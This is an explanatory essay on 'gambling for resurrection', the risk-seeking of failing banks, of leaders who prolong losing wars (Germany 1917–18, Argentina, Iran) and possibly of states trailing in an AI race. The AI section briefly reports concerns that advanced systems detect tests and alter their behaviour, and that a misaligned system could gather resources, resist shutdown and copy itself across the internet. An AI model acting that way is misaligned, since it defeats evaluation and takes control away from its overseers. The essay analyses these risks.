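# Gambling for Resurrection: Would a State Losing an AI Race Accept the Risk of Catastrophe?

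## What does it mean to gamble for resurrection?

Gambling for resurrection means choosing a risky course with a poor average outcome because it offers a chance to escape an expected loss. Economists used the phrase for failing banks, and political scientists then applied it to leaders who keep fighting wars they are losing. A state that has fallen behind a rival in developing the most capable artificial intelligence might gamble in the same way by deploying a system before anyone has established that it is safe.

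The mechanism is easiest to see in banks. American "thrifts", or savings and loans, took in deposits and made home loans. Around 1980, according to the American Historical Association, those loans earned single-digit returns while the thrifts paid depositors double-digit interest. By 1981, 85% of the roughly 3,750 federally insured thrifts were losing money, and regulators let many insolvent ones stay open. Romer and Weingast (1991) explain in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* that the owners of an insolvent thrift "had little or nothing to lose" if a risky investment failed, since the deposit insurer, and behind it the taxpayer, would cover the extra loss. If the investment paid off, the owners kept the gain.

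A hypothetical thrift owes its depositors 100 and holds assets worth 90. The insurer pays any shortfall, and the owner keeps any surplus.

| Choice | Final value of the assets | Average value | Owner's average gain | Insurer's average bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 90 for certain | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Narrow bet | 80 or 100, even odds | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Wide bet | 60 or 120, even odds | 90 | 10 | 20 |
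| Long shot | 50 (80% chance) or 140 (20%) | 68 | 8 | 40 |

The narrow bet, the wide bet and holding all have the same average result, but they differ in spread, which is how far the possible results lie from that average. Of the three, only the wide bet is worth anything to the owner, because only it can end above 100. The long shot is a bad investment by any ordinary standard, since it lowers the average from 90 to 68, but the owner still prefers it to holding.

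The reason is a payoff floor, the point below which further losses no longer hurt the person deciding. This owner gets nothing whether the assets end at 80 or at 50, so a wider spread of outcomes improves the good results without making the bad ones any worse for the owner. If the same owner had assets of 130 and were offered the long shot with the same swings of 40 down or 50 up, it would bring an average gain of 16, against 30 for holding. The owner would turn it down because the starting position is different, even though their temperament is the same.

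The most a political leader usually stands to lose is office. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, model a leader who cares only about staying in power and needs the backing of more than half of a selectorate, the people whose support keeps a leader in place. When a war is going so badly that removal is likely anyway, a slightly worse result barely changes the leader's prospects, while a much better one could rescue them. The leader therefore seeks risk when outcomes are bad and avoids it when they are good. To isolate the effect of variance, Goemans and Fey let leaders choose only among gambles with the same average outcome. They treat ending a war as "a choice of variance" because a settlement removes the variance that comes with fighting on. Commanders can also deliberately increase variance. For example, moving soldiers from one stretch of the front to mass them elsewhere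 raises both the chance of a breakthrough and the chance that the enemy breaks through the weakened stretch.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "gambling for resurrection" was used in banking before it was applied to war, though it is sometimes credited to the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke. Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, called the behaviour "endgame gambles" and "risky endgame plays". Romer and Weingast, in a chapter from a May 1990 conference, treated "gambling for resurrection" as an existing label. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, listed "gambling on resurrection" among economists' nicknames for it, next to "fourth-quarter football". Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the phrase to a leader who continues an unsuccessful war because stopping it would mean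 removal from office.

Akerlof and Romer doubted that "gambling for resurrection" described the thrifts very well. A lender betting on a profit checks its borrowers, but many thrifts did not bother to have borrowers fill out loan applications. They argued that the owners were looting the thrifts, paying themselves more than the firms were worth and leaving the debts to the government. A gambler for resurrection, by contrast, wants the bet to succeed and will take any precaution that has no drawback. A state gambling in this sense would skip safety work that slowed it down but still do the rest.

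### The same bet with an AI system

A trailing state would be gambling for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate every rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AI might provide one. Systems that help design their own successors could start a self-reinforcing cycle of improvement, and being first to start it would then matter more than being some months behind. Some analysts also fear that very advanced AI could neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. But the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to work even against superintelligent systems, and some writers think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If these doubts are correct,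 a trailing state would have little to gain from the gamble.

To get there sooner, the trailing state would cut vetting, which means testing and correcting an AI system before use to check that it is safe and stays under human control. Vetting takes time because of problems that are hard to engineer away. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so a system that behaves well in training may act differently elsewhere. The most advanced systems can also often tell when they are being tested, and they sometimes adjust their behaviour. Rendall and colleagues conclude that developing highly capable AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely.

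The losing state would risk an AI catastrophe, meaning a disaster that is caused by a system its makers cannot control and is severe enough to harm the deploying state, its rivals and third countries. A system whose goals differ from its makers' would have reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off, and it could copy itself across the internet, so borders would not contain it. The formal model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also assumes that a "disaster" strikes all the states in the race, which trade safety against performance. The probability of such a disaster is disputed, and Rendall and colleagues say that none of these scenarios is a foregone conclusion.

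The comparison with banking is weaker here because a state has no insurer to absorb its worst losses, as a thrift owner does. If there is a payoff floor in the AI case, it must exist because defeat would be about as bad as catastrophe, or because the leader would personally face the same fate in either case.

Several writers think that states might take the bet regardless. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of risky technology races, finds that a highly adversarial laggard close behind the leader is "willing to cut corners to gamble for advantage". A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes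 a related motive for launching an unfinished and unsafe system, which is simply to stop the rival from deploying first. This is pre-emption, and a state that was level or ahead could reason the same way, whereas a state gambling for resurrection expects to lose.

### How much risk would be worth taking?

A short calculation shows what the decision depends on. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs.

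We can score each outcome of the race by how bad it is for the decision-maker. Victory scores 0, catastrophe scores 1, and defeat scores e, a number in between. The symbol comes from a 2016 race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In that model, e stands for "enmity" and measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. A decision-maker with e = 0.3 would be indifferent between certain defeat and a gamble with a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 70% chance of victory.

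Suppose that deploying an unvetted system wins the race with probability p (the win chance) and causes a catastrophe with probability d (the catastrophe chance). Otherwise the gamble fails and the state is defeated, as it would have been anyway. The average cost of gambling is then d + (1 − p − d)e, and the cost of accepting defeat is e. Gambling is no worse when

$$d + (1 - p - d)\,e \le e$$

$$d\,(1 - e) \le p\,e, \quad\text{so}\quad d \le d^* = \frac{p\,e}{1 - e}$$

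The left side of the second line is the chance of catastrophe times how much worse catastrophe is than defeat, and the right side is the chance of winning times how much better winning is than defeat. The tolerable risk, d*, is the highest chance of catastrophe at which the gamble is still no worse for the decider than accepting defeat. Since p and d cannot add up to more than 1, d* cannot exceed 1 − p.

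With a win chance of 20%, the results are:

| Cost of defeat (e) | Tolerable risk (d*) | Chance of ordinary defeat at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.6% | 71.4% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0% |

The tolerable risk is proportional to e/(1 − e), so it rises slowly at first and then very fast as e increases. At e = 0.5, the decider will accept one percentage point of catastrophe risk for each percentage point of win chance. At e = 0.8, the decider will accept four, and so would take a 20% risk of catastrophe for even a 5% win chance. With a 20% win chance, the limit at e = 0.8 reaches its cap of 80%, where the only possible outcomes are victory and catastrophe. The "double-digit risk" that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear can become tolerable at a much lower e. With a 20% win chance, the decider would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe once defeat is a third as bad as catastrophe.

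The payoff floor appears in the formula as e = 1. If catastrophe is no worse for the decider than defeat, as is the case for the thrift owner, the left side of the inequality is zero, and any gamble with some chance of winning is worth taking, however dangerous.

In the illustration, a state that holds back is certain to lose the race but faces no risk of catastrophe. If it could still win with some probability q, then p in the formula becomes p − q, the amount by which gambling raises its chance of winning. That increase may be small for a state that is only slightly behind. But holding back is less attractive if the leading state is cutting corners too, because accepting defeat then carries its own risk of catastrophe.

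Models of these races often give victory, defeat and catastrophe separate payoffs, though the numbers vary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, and assigns 1 to a safe win, 1 − W to a safe loss and −C to a catastrophe. On the scale above, e equals W/(1 + C). If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and catastrophe lies as far below zero as victory lies above it (C = 1), then e, the loss from defeat, is 0.5. If catastrophe is much worse than that, both e and the tolerable risk are smaller.

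### Three claims that share the phrase

The claim that a losing state will gamble can mean any of three things, which the formula helps to distinguish. Suppose an untested system has a 20% chance of winning and a 15% chance of catastrophe.

One claim is that defeat may be so terrible for a country that the bet serves the national interest. If the harm of defeat to the nation is set at 0.5, the tolerable risk is 20%, so a 15% chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Taking the bet then involves no misjudgment or betrayal, and a critic would have to argue that losing an AI race is less terrible than the nation supposes, or that the odds are worse.

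Another claim is that a leader may accept risks that the nation should refuse, because the leader has more to lose from defeat. Suppose the nation's cost of defeat is only 0.3, so the highest risk it should accept is 8.6%. If the leader expects defeat to end in removal or worse, and so has a personal cost of defeat of 0.8, the leader will accept a higher risk. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the leader acts on the nation's behalf but has different interests. Downs and Rocke wrote about this conflict in wars that a leader continues but a well-informed public would end.

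The remaining claim is psychological: people who are losing find risk more attractive than they otherwise would. In this case, nation and leader agree that e is 0.3, and the limit is 8.6% for both, but the leader takes the 15% risk anyway because he is losing. The claim usually rests on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. Goemans and Fey explicitly do not rely on that theory. In their account, leaders seek risk because of how they keep office.

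All three look the same from outside because in each case a trailing state deploys something it has not vetted. Evidence for one can therefore too easily be mistaken for evidence for another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged in a simulated race showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option. Psychology may explain this, but a calculating player might also have chosen the unsafe option because it offered a way to catch up. The paper concludes that competition shaped the choices, and not risk preferences alone.

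The leader may also favour less risk than the nation does. Downs and Rocke analysed overly passive executives as well as overly aggressive ones. A leader whose position would survive defeat intact may have a lower e than the country, and would then turn down a gamble that was in the national interest.

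## Why would a leader prolong a war the country is losing?

Removing leaders who lose wars stops some reckless wars from starting, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to keep fighting. The leader expects to lose office when the war ends, while other people suffer through each extra month of fighting.

### Judging leaders by results

Downs and Rocke start from the premise that a head of state usually knows much more than the citizens about how a foreign war is likely to go. Even afterwards, citizens cannot reliably tell a sensible war that went badly from a foolish one, because chance plays a large part in both. So they have to decide whether to keep the leader based on how the war turned out, rather than on whether it was a good idea when it began. As Goemans and Fey describe the model, citizens also do not know whether their leader is adventurous or timid.

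Suppose, for illustration, that an adventurous leader values staying in office at 10 units and the glory of fighting at 3, win or lose. He privately knows that a proposed war has a 40% chance of victory. If citizens never punished defeat, he would start the war for the glory. If they remove every leader who loses a war, starting this one gives him a 60% chance of losing office, which is an average loss of 6 for a gain of 3, so he stays at peace. Under this rule he will start a war only if the chance of victory is at least 70%, and citizens don't need to know the odds to restrain him.

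Suppose the leader starts a war with an 80% chance of victory and it goes badly. A year later he privately puts the chance at 10%. If he makes peace, citizens see a defeat and remove him. If he fights for another year, he has a 10% chance of keeping office, which is worth 10 to him, so fighting is worth 1 to him and peace is worth nothing. If victory is worth 20 to the country and another year of war does 8 worth of harm, the country loses 8 for an average gain of 2. Citizens would stop the war if they knew the odds, but they don't, and the leader has no reason to tell them.

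Forgiving leaders who admit failure early would give them less reason to prolong a losing war, but it would also let an adventurous leader start the 40% war, collect his 3, and make peace at the first bad news without losing anything. Citizens could safely forgive unlucky leaders only if they could tell them from reckless ones, and they can't. Downs and Rocke call the effect paradoxical because the penalty that deters bad wars also prolongs them.

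The penalty also falls on leaders who did nothing wrong. A leader who starts only wars with an 80% chance of victory will still lose one in five on average. Downs and Rocke say this harms the citizens, who may remove a capable leader from office, as well as the leader, who made the best decision available.

### When a leader can lose more than office

In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) distinguishes three fates for a leader who loses a war: staying in power, losing power without further punishment, and losing power and being exiled, imprisoned or killed. The outcome depends on the size of the defeat and the type of regime.

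A highly repressive dictatorship can often suppress the anger that follows a moderate defeat, so its leader may survive one. A democratic leader who loses moderately is likely to lose office but not liberty or life. Mixed regimes fall between the two. They are only partly repressive, consist of several competing groups, and exclude a large part of the population from power. Their leaders have made enemies but lack the means to suppress them all. According to Goemans, only these leaders are likely to lose power and be punished further whether the defeat is moderate or disastrous.

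For example, suppose a leader values keeping power at 1, losing it without punishment at 0.5, and losing it with punishment at 0. The leader can settle now for a moderate defeat or fight on, with a 20% chance of victory and an 80% chance of disaster. Disaster brings punishment under any regime.

| Regime | Leader's score after a moderate defeat | Average score from fighting on | Chance of victory needed to justify fighting on |
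|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.5 | 0.2 | More than 50% |
| Dictatorship | 1 | 0.2 | No chance is high enough |
| Mixed regime | 0 | 0.2 | Any chance at all |

For the leader of a mixed regime, a moderate defeat is already as bad as a total one, but a dictator has a great deal to protect by settling. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans therefore expects both democracies and autocracies to pull out of losing wars, democracies to appease the public and autocracies to avoid being overthrown by internal enemies. He expects mixed regimes to fight on in the hope of reversing their losses.

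The result for democracies is the fragile one because it depends on a democratic leader losing more than office in a disastrous defeat. If the leader would lose only office in either an ordinary or a disastrous defeat, fighting on scores 0.6 on average (20% of 1 plus 80% of 0.5) and settling scores 0.5, so the democratic leader gambles too. Downs and Rocke describe this situation, and their mechanism works only where a public can actually remove its leader. The two theories therefore lead to different predictions about democracies because they differ on how much worse a disaster would be for the leader than an ordinary defeat.

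Goemans's reasoning also implies that a leader who faces punishment for any defeat may demand more as the country's prospects get worse. A state that discovers it is weaker than it thought should normally ask for less, but for this leader a modest settlement is no safer personally than a collapse. Meanwhile, the population's sacrifices keep growing, so the leader must bring home more to satisfy it. The leader may therefore need better terms just when the army is less able to win them.

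Goemans and Fey see this in Germany in December 1916. Its leaders had become pessimistic about the war, yet they increased their demands, mainly for things that would compensate the German people: land for settlement, raw materials, and money from the enemy in place of higher taxes. But they were willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions, and they dropped their demand for German "protection" of the Flemish coast, even though both concessions made Germany harder to defend. They put economic gains ahead of military security, which fits a leadership worried about its own population.

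### How a leader indifferent to risk comes to seek it

In Goemans and Fey's model, a leader can have reason to prolong a losing war even when everyone knows how the war is going and the leader risks losing only office. The fixes suggested by the two earlier theories, an informed public and a milder political system, may therefore not be enough.

The leader in the model is also risk-neutral about office, so a 50% chance of keeping it is worth exactly half as much as keeping it for certain. Any willingness to take risks in the war must therefore come from how the leader's chance of staying in office depends on support.

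The model measures the outcome of the war as a share x of whatever is in dispute, from 0 (total defeat) to 1 (total victory). Each of the n members of the selectorate supports the leader with a probability s that rises with x. In the simplest version s equals x, so a leader who wins 40% of the stake has a 40% chance of each member's support. Goemans and Fey approximate the leader's chance of getting the majority needed to stay as

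$$P(\text{keeps office}) \approx \Phi\left[\sqrt{n}\,\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. For a selectorate of 200, the formula gives these results:

| Share of the stake won | Chance of keeping office |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Almost 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 92% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% |

Support rises steadily with the share, but the leader's chance of survival follows an S-shaped curve. Raising the share from 0.3 to 0.4 adds about 8 percentage points to that chance, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 42. Above 0.5, the gains shrink again, and the last step in the table adds only 8 points.

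Suppose a leader's war is certain to end with a share of 0.4, which gives the leader an 8% chance of keeping office. A new offensive would bring either 0.2 or 0.6 with even odds. The average is still 0.4, so the country gains nothing on balance. But the leader has almost no chance of keeping office at 0.2 and a 92% chance at 0.6, so the offensive raises the overall chance to 46%, and the leader launches it. If the war were instead certain to end at 0.6, the same leader would refuse an even gamble between 0.4 and 0.8, because it would cut the chance of keeping office from 92% to 54%.

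The offensive could be much worse for the country without changing the leader's mind. If the bad result were total defeat instead of 0.2, the average would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, but the leader's chance of staying in office would still be 46%, because a leader who gets 0.2 almost certainly loses office anyway. Goemans and Fey note that their result would also hold for gambles that lower the average.

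Goemans and Fey also work out the leader's best possible gamble that leaves the average outcome unchanged. With a starting point of 0.4 and 200 members, it is roughly a 65% chance of winning 0.61 of the stake and a 35% chance of total defeat, which gives the leader a 62% chance of staying in power. The gamble risks total defeat for a modest win because the leader needs only a safe majority. They acknowledge that real commanders cannot set odds this precisely, so the calculation shows what kind of gamble a leader would prefer, not what an army could achieve.

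In the model, the public knows all of this and still cannot prevent it. Voters would do better if they could promise not to punish a leader who starts from a bad position, since the leader would then have no reason to gamble. But once a bad result has arrived, they have no reason to keep the leader who delivered it. Goemans and Fey attribute the problem to this inability to commit, while Downs and Rocke attribute it to missing information. The difference matters in practice because a free press and honest generals might inform voters but would not make their promise credible.

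The model leaves out what happens to leaders after they lose office, which is central to Goemans's earlier theory. Including it can reverse the leader's choice. In the example, the best gamble raises the leader's chance of survival by 54 percentage points but carries a 35% chance of total defeat. If total defeat brought an extra punishment more than about one and a half times as bad as losing office, the leader would do better to accept the 0.4 than to gamble.

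Goemans and Fey also suspect that a larger selectorate makes leaders more extreme in both directions, because a majority is easier to predict in a larger group. With 2,000 members, a leader with a guaranteed share of 0.4 has practically no chance of a majority, while an even gamble between 0.2 and 0.6 gives about a 50% chance. Taken alone, this would make democratic leaders more willing to gamble than Goemans expects. But Goemans and Fey add that democratic leaders may have better prospects after leaving office, and leave the comparison between regimes to later research.

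### Why not make a deal?

Gambling on a war is wasteful, so there should be a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) set the standard test for any theory of why wars happen, which is whether it explains why the states didn't reach such a bargain. He imagines two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight a war that either side has a 50% chance of winning, with the winner taking the whole $100. War is then worth $30 to each of them on average, so any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

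The argument also applies to a state that is losing. If its chance of victory falls to 20%, war is worth nothing to it on average and $60 to its rival, so both should prefer a settlement that gives the weaker state anything between $0 and $40. Those terms would be poor for the weaker state, but still better than fighting. A complete explanation therefore has to show why the two sides cannot find a settlement that both prefer, not just why a losing state might find fighting attractive.

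Fearon's result holds only if the states do not enjoy risk, and he thought few leaders did. He compared a leader who seeks risk to a compulsive gambler, who keeps accepting bets until the state and the regime are gone. Goemans and Fey reply that such a gambler seeks risk in every situation, while the leader they describe does not. Fearon had also deliberately excluded cases like theirs. He treats each state as a single actor and, in a footnote, sets aside wars fought for leaders' private benefit, though he calls them "very important empirically."

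Goemans and Fey model a war between leaders who care about staying in office. The winning side offers terms, and the losing side accepts them or gambles. Suppose the winner expects 80% of the stake, and its leader needs half of the stake for an even chance of staying in office. People on the losing side care so much about the war that their leader needs two-thirds for the same chance. These shares add up to more than the whole stake, so no division gives both leaders even odds. With 200 members in each selectorate, the winner would have to concede about 60% of the stake to stop the gamble. That would leave the winning leader with an 8% chance of staying in office, compared with 76% if the loser gambles.

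If the losing leader needed only 40% of the stake, the winner could end the war by conceding about 38% of it. The winner would then have a 95% chance of surviving, compared with 82% if the loser gambled, so the two would settle. Whether a losing leader gambles therefore depends partly on the opponent, who can sometimes prevent it by offering generous terms but may find those terms too dangerous at home.

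Davis (2021), in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, applies the objection to politics within a country. If a war is good for a leader or a powerful faction but bad for the country, the country should be able to pay them to accept peace. In Fearon's example of $100 with even odds, suppose the average $30 from war would go entirely to a faction whose support the government needs, while a peaceful split would bring $50 to everyone else. The government can accept peace, take $31 from those who gained by it, and give that money to the faction. The faction then gets $1 more than it would average from war, and everyone else keeps $19 instead of nothing. This works even if the government values the faction 1,000 times as much as everyone else, because peace gives the government more to distribute.

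A conflict of interest inside a country therefore does not explain war by itself. Davis argues that something must also obstruct the payments, and he calls such obstacles "redistributive frictions". Taxes waste some of what they raise, and a government might do itself serious political damage by taking money from soldiers to enrich arms manufacturers. If two-thirds of every dollar were lost in the transfer, even the entire $50 would give the faction only about $17, and it would still prefer the war.

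In the First World War, Britain's leaders could keep working-class support by extending the vote as well as by winning, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate. Germany's rulers could also have offered political reform, but Goemans and Fey argue that they would then have lost the power they were fighting to keep. Because they refused reform, they needed the spoils of war to keep workers' support.

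For a leader clinging to office, though, waste matters less than timing, which Davis accepts is the obstacle. In the earlier example of the failing war, another year of fighting leaves the country 6 worse off on average and is worth only 1 to the leader. A payment of 2 to the leader for making peace would leave both better off, even after any plausible waste. But the payment would fall due after the war, when the people who promised it would have no reason to pay.

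A leader may prolong a losing war because citizens can't credibly promise a reward for ending it. Suppose they offer the leader a pension and a safe retirement in exchange for peace. Once the war ends, the citizens have what they wanted, and keeping their promise means spending money on the person who lost the war. A new government may be even less willing to keep it, especially if the leader's rivals run it. The leader expects this and fights on. Paying first doesn't solve the problem, because the leader could take the money and continue the war. Nobody can guarantee continued office in advance either, because it lasts only as long as supporters choose to renew it.

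The promise is hardest to believe in the regimes where Goemans expects the most gambling. There the leader is asking to stay free or alive, and those who would have to grant this include people the regime shut out of power. A guarantor both sides trusted could help by holding the money or offering asylum. But Downs and Rocke's argument suggests that even a perfectly reliable pardon could encourage reckless wars, because a leader who can count on a safe exit has less to fear from starting one.

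## Do losing leaders and trailing states really gamble?

Some losing leaders do gamble. Germany's leaders took two enormous risks in 1917 and 1918 because they expected to lose the First World War, and their surviving minutes, diaries and memoirs show what they were thinking. But a few famous wars can't show how common such gambling is, so political scientists have studied data on hundreds of leaders. The data only partly support the theory.

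### Germany's submarines, 1917

At the end of 1916 Germany was considering whether to let its submarines sink any merchant ship near Britain without warning, including neutral ones. This policy, unrestricted submarine warfare, might cut off Britain's supplies, but it would probably bring the United States into the war. Germany had tried it in 1915 and again in 1916, but backed down both times when neutral countries, above all the United States, protested and threatened to retaliate.

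Germany's leaders thought they were losing. According to Goemans and Fey, they had concluded by November 1914 that they could not win while the alliance against them held together. Their offensive at Verdun failed in 1916. Baron Flotow, an Austrian diplomat, reported the German view that time favoured the enemy and that Germany and its allies would have no prospect of success if they fought on after 1917.

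Germany's leaders also feared how people at home would react to a poor peace. The Socialists had become the largest party in parliament at the last election before the war. Because the leaders had ruled out political reform, generals and industrialists warned that an "insufficient peace", which left the people with nothing but higher taxes, would bring down the monarchy. Britain's terms were even worse than that. On 19 December 1916 its new prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded full reparations and the removal of the "Prussian military caste". British leaders knew that Germany would refuse. Nine days later the Cabinet heard that Germany would probably turn to unrestricted submarine warfare, but it did not soften its terms because it expected to win anyway.

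In a memorandum that December, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, calculated that submarines could sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and that Britain would ask for peace within five months, before American help could make a difference. He gave no odds. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing bet with Germany's existence at stake. He objected that nobody could prove whether it would work, and he asked where Germany would stand if the admirals were wrong. The Admiralty replied by asking where he expected to stand in the autumn if Germany had not used its submarines and exhaustion forced it to beg for peace.

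After meeting the navy's leaders on 8 January 1917, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, who commanded the army, noted, "We count upon war with America". His deputy, Erich Ludendorff, hoped to leave Britain so short of ships that it would accept a "sensible peace", but did not expect to defeat it completely. The emperor approved the campaign the next day, and it began on 1 February. The United States declared war on 6 April. That month the submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, well above Holtzendorff's target. Britain then began to group its merchant ships in escorted convoys, its losses fell, and it did not ask for peace.

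Goemans and Fey argue that the campaign was a gamble in the strict sense, because it widened the range of possible outcomes without improving the average. They reject the idea that Germany was signalling its resolve, since it had already sent the same signal twice. They also do not think the United States would have joined the war anyway, because President Wilson had just won re-election on a promise to stay out.

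The evidence is good but uneven. Several of the most telling quotations come from memoirs that Ludendorff and Bethmann Hollweg published after the war, when both had reason to say they had had no choice. Hindenburg's note of 8 January is stronger evidence because he wrote it before anyone knew the result. Also, anyone who fully believed Holtzendorff's figures was not gambling for resurrection, because those figures made the campaign the best plan available.

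It is harder to say whether the leaders were betraying the nation. In July 1917 a majority in the German parliament voted for a peace without forced annexations, which suggests that many Germans could have accepted terms that their rulers could not. But some workers' organisations, too, had wanted an indemnity from the enemy, and Britain was not offering a mild peace to anyone.

The leaders also underestimated their chance of success without the gamble, which is q in the earlier formula. Revolution broke out in Russia five weeks after the campaign began, and by December Russia had stopped fighting. If Germany had held back its submarines, it might have faced Britain and France on a single main front, without the Americans.

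### The offensives of 1918

Russia's collapse allowed Ludendorff to move dozens of divisions to the west and attack before the Americans arrived in strength. In February 1918 Prince Max of Baden, who became chancellor that autumn, asked him what would happen if the offensive failed. By the prince's account, Ludendorff answered that Germany would then have to perish. He spoke as though all of Germany had a payoff floor, but only he and the regime had one, because most Germans would still have to live in the country afterwards.

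The attack began on 21 March and gained more ground than either side had taken on that front for years, but it did not defeat the Allies. Ludendorff then launched four more offensives. Goemans and Fey think this persistence is typical of a gambler, because the later attacks used up trained assault troops whom Germany could not replace. They suggest reading the whole war as a series of growing bets, starting with German attempts to stir up revolution in Russia in 1915. The last bet came in October 1918, when the naval command ordered the fleet out for a final battle. The sailors mutinied, and the mutiny grew into the revolution that the leadership had been fighting to prevent.

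The emperor fled to the Netherlands and Ludendorff to Sweden. Hindenburg, who had backed both gambles, became president of Germany in 1925, so for him, at least, defeat was much less ruinous than the regime had feared.

### Argentina in 1982 and Iran in 1988

Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory that it claims, is a weaker example of gambling for resurrection than its reputation suggests. General Leopoldo Galtieri's military junta faced a severe economic crisis, and its troops landed on 2 April 1982, three days after police broke up a large trade-union protest in Buenos Aires. That timing makes the invasion look like a desperate attempt to win back the public. However, the junta had been planning it for months and expected Britain to protest and then negotiate, which suggests that it misjudged the risk rather than knowingly accepting a long shot.

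The theory fits better after the British fleet sailed. Crowds had cheered the landing, so a withdrawal would have humiliated the junta, which rejected the compromises American mediators proposed. Argentina surrendered on 14 June. Galtieri's fellow officers forced him out within days, and a military court later sentenced him to prison for his handling of the war.

Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, settled when his war with Iraq turned against him. By 1982 Iran had driven Iraq's invading army out of most of its territory, but Khomeini rejected a ceasefire and carried the war into Iraq. In 1988 Iraq used chemical weapons to retake the ground it had lost, and American warships were fighting Iran's navy in the Gulf. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards wrote to Khomeini that Iran could not expect victory for another five years, and then only with huge quantities of new weapons.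 In July Khomeini accepted a ceasefire, which he compared to drinking poison. He remained in power until he died the following year.

Goemans's theory of regimes roughly predicts this, since Khomeini had already crushed his main opponents and could survive a disappointing peace. But he could have stopped six years earlier, and the military news, not his security at home, explains why he changed his mind in 1988. Fear of an uprising can also push a ruler towards peace. In 1905 Russia's Nicholas II ended a losing war with Japan as revolution spread at home, where he needed his troops.

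Cases like these are a poor guide to how often losing leaders gamble, because historians are more likely to write about a dramatic gamble than a settlement. Suppose 100 leaders are losing wars, and 20 gamble while 80 settle. If historians write at length about 15 of the gambles and 10 of the settlements, a reader of all 25 accounts will conclude that 60% of losing leaders gamble, when the true figure is 20%. Goemans and Fey chose the German case because the gamble was so important, and they say that it cannot replace a test on a large sample.

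### What the data on leaders show

A proper test has to include the leaders who did nothing memorable. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza's *Introducing Archigos* presents a dataset built for this purpose. It lists the leaders of independent states since 1875 and records how each gained and lost power and what happened to them afterwards.

*Which Way Out* (Goemans 2008) finds that how leaders lose office strongly affects their later fate. Most who leave in a regular manner, for example after an election, go home unharmed, while exile, prison or death is common among those removed by a coup or revolt. A leader who expects to lose an election therefore has much more left to protect than one who expects a coup.

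This distinction helps to explain a 2003 finding by Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans that leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose, the opposite of what a simple version of the theory implies. In their book *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), they separated the two ways of losing office and examined more than 80 years of conflicts. Leaders at risk of forcible removal were more likely to start a conflict, while those who expected to leave office in a regular way had little to gain from one and much to lose.

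But even a strong link between fear of a coup and war does not prove that leaders are gambling. Chiozza and Goemans point out that fighting can help a threatened leader directly, whether or not it ends in victory. War can send a restless army away from the capital, or let the leader attack a neighbour that shelters exiled opponents. A leader who fights for these reasons is reducing a danger at home and does not depend on an unlikely victory.

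Alexandre Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, considered both how much the result of a war affects a leader's chance of staying in office and how bad losing office is for the leader. When both are small, the leader can make concessions at little personal risk. They found that this reasoning correctly predicted which kinds of non-democratic regime were more often involved in wars. They also found that the way a war ends has relatively little effect on whether a democratic leader stays in office, and that democratic leaders fare relatively well after losing office. If so, the mechanism that Downs and Rocke described, in which voters remove a leader for losing, may be weak in democracies, where voters have the power to do this.

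Other researchers dispute this. Sarah Croco and Jessica Weeks, in *War outcomes and leader tenure*, note that studies disagree on whether democratic leaders or autocrats are the most sensitive to the outcome of a war. They argue that both sides have overlooked whether the public blames the leader for entering the war, and whether the country's institutions make a leader easy to remove.

Blame seems to matter a good deal. *The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco 2011) calls a leader "culpable" if that leader was in power when the war began, or took over midway and has a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Its data cover 85 wars and 396 wartime leaders. Domestic audiences tended to punish culpable leaders who lost and to spare the others. Culpable leaders were also more likely to end up with a favourable result, and they may have held out for better terms because they expected to be punished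 for bad ones. But part of the difference would appear even if nobody gambled, since leaders try to start wars they can win, and successors often take over because the war is going badly.

The most direct statistical test concerns civil wars. In *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (2015), Prorok argues that leaders who are responsible for a war will gamble for resurrection, so they should compromise less and end more often in a major victory or a total defeat. These leaders were 315% more likely than others to reach one of those two extremes, and 69% less likely to make concessions to end the war. If 10% of other leaders reached an extreme outcome and 50% made concessions, for example, the figures for responsible leaders would be about 42% and 16%.

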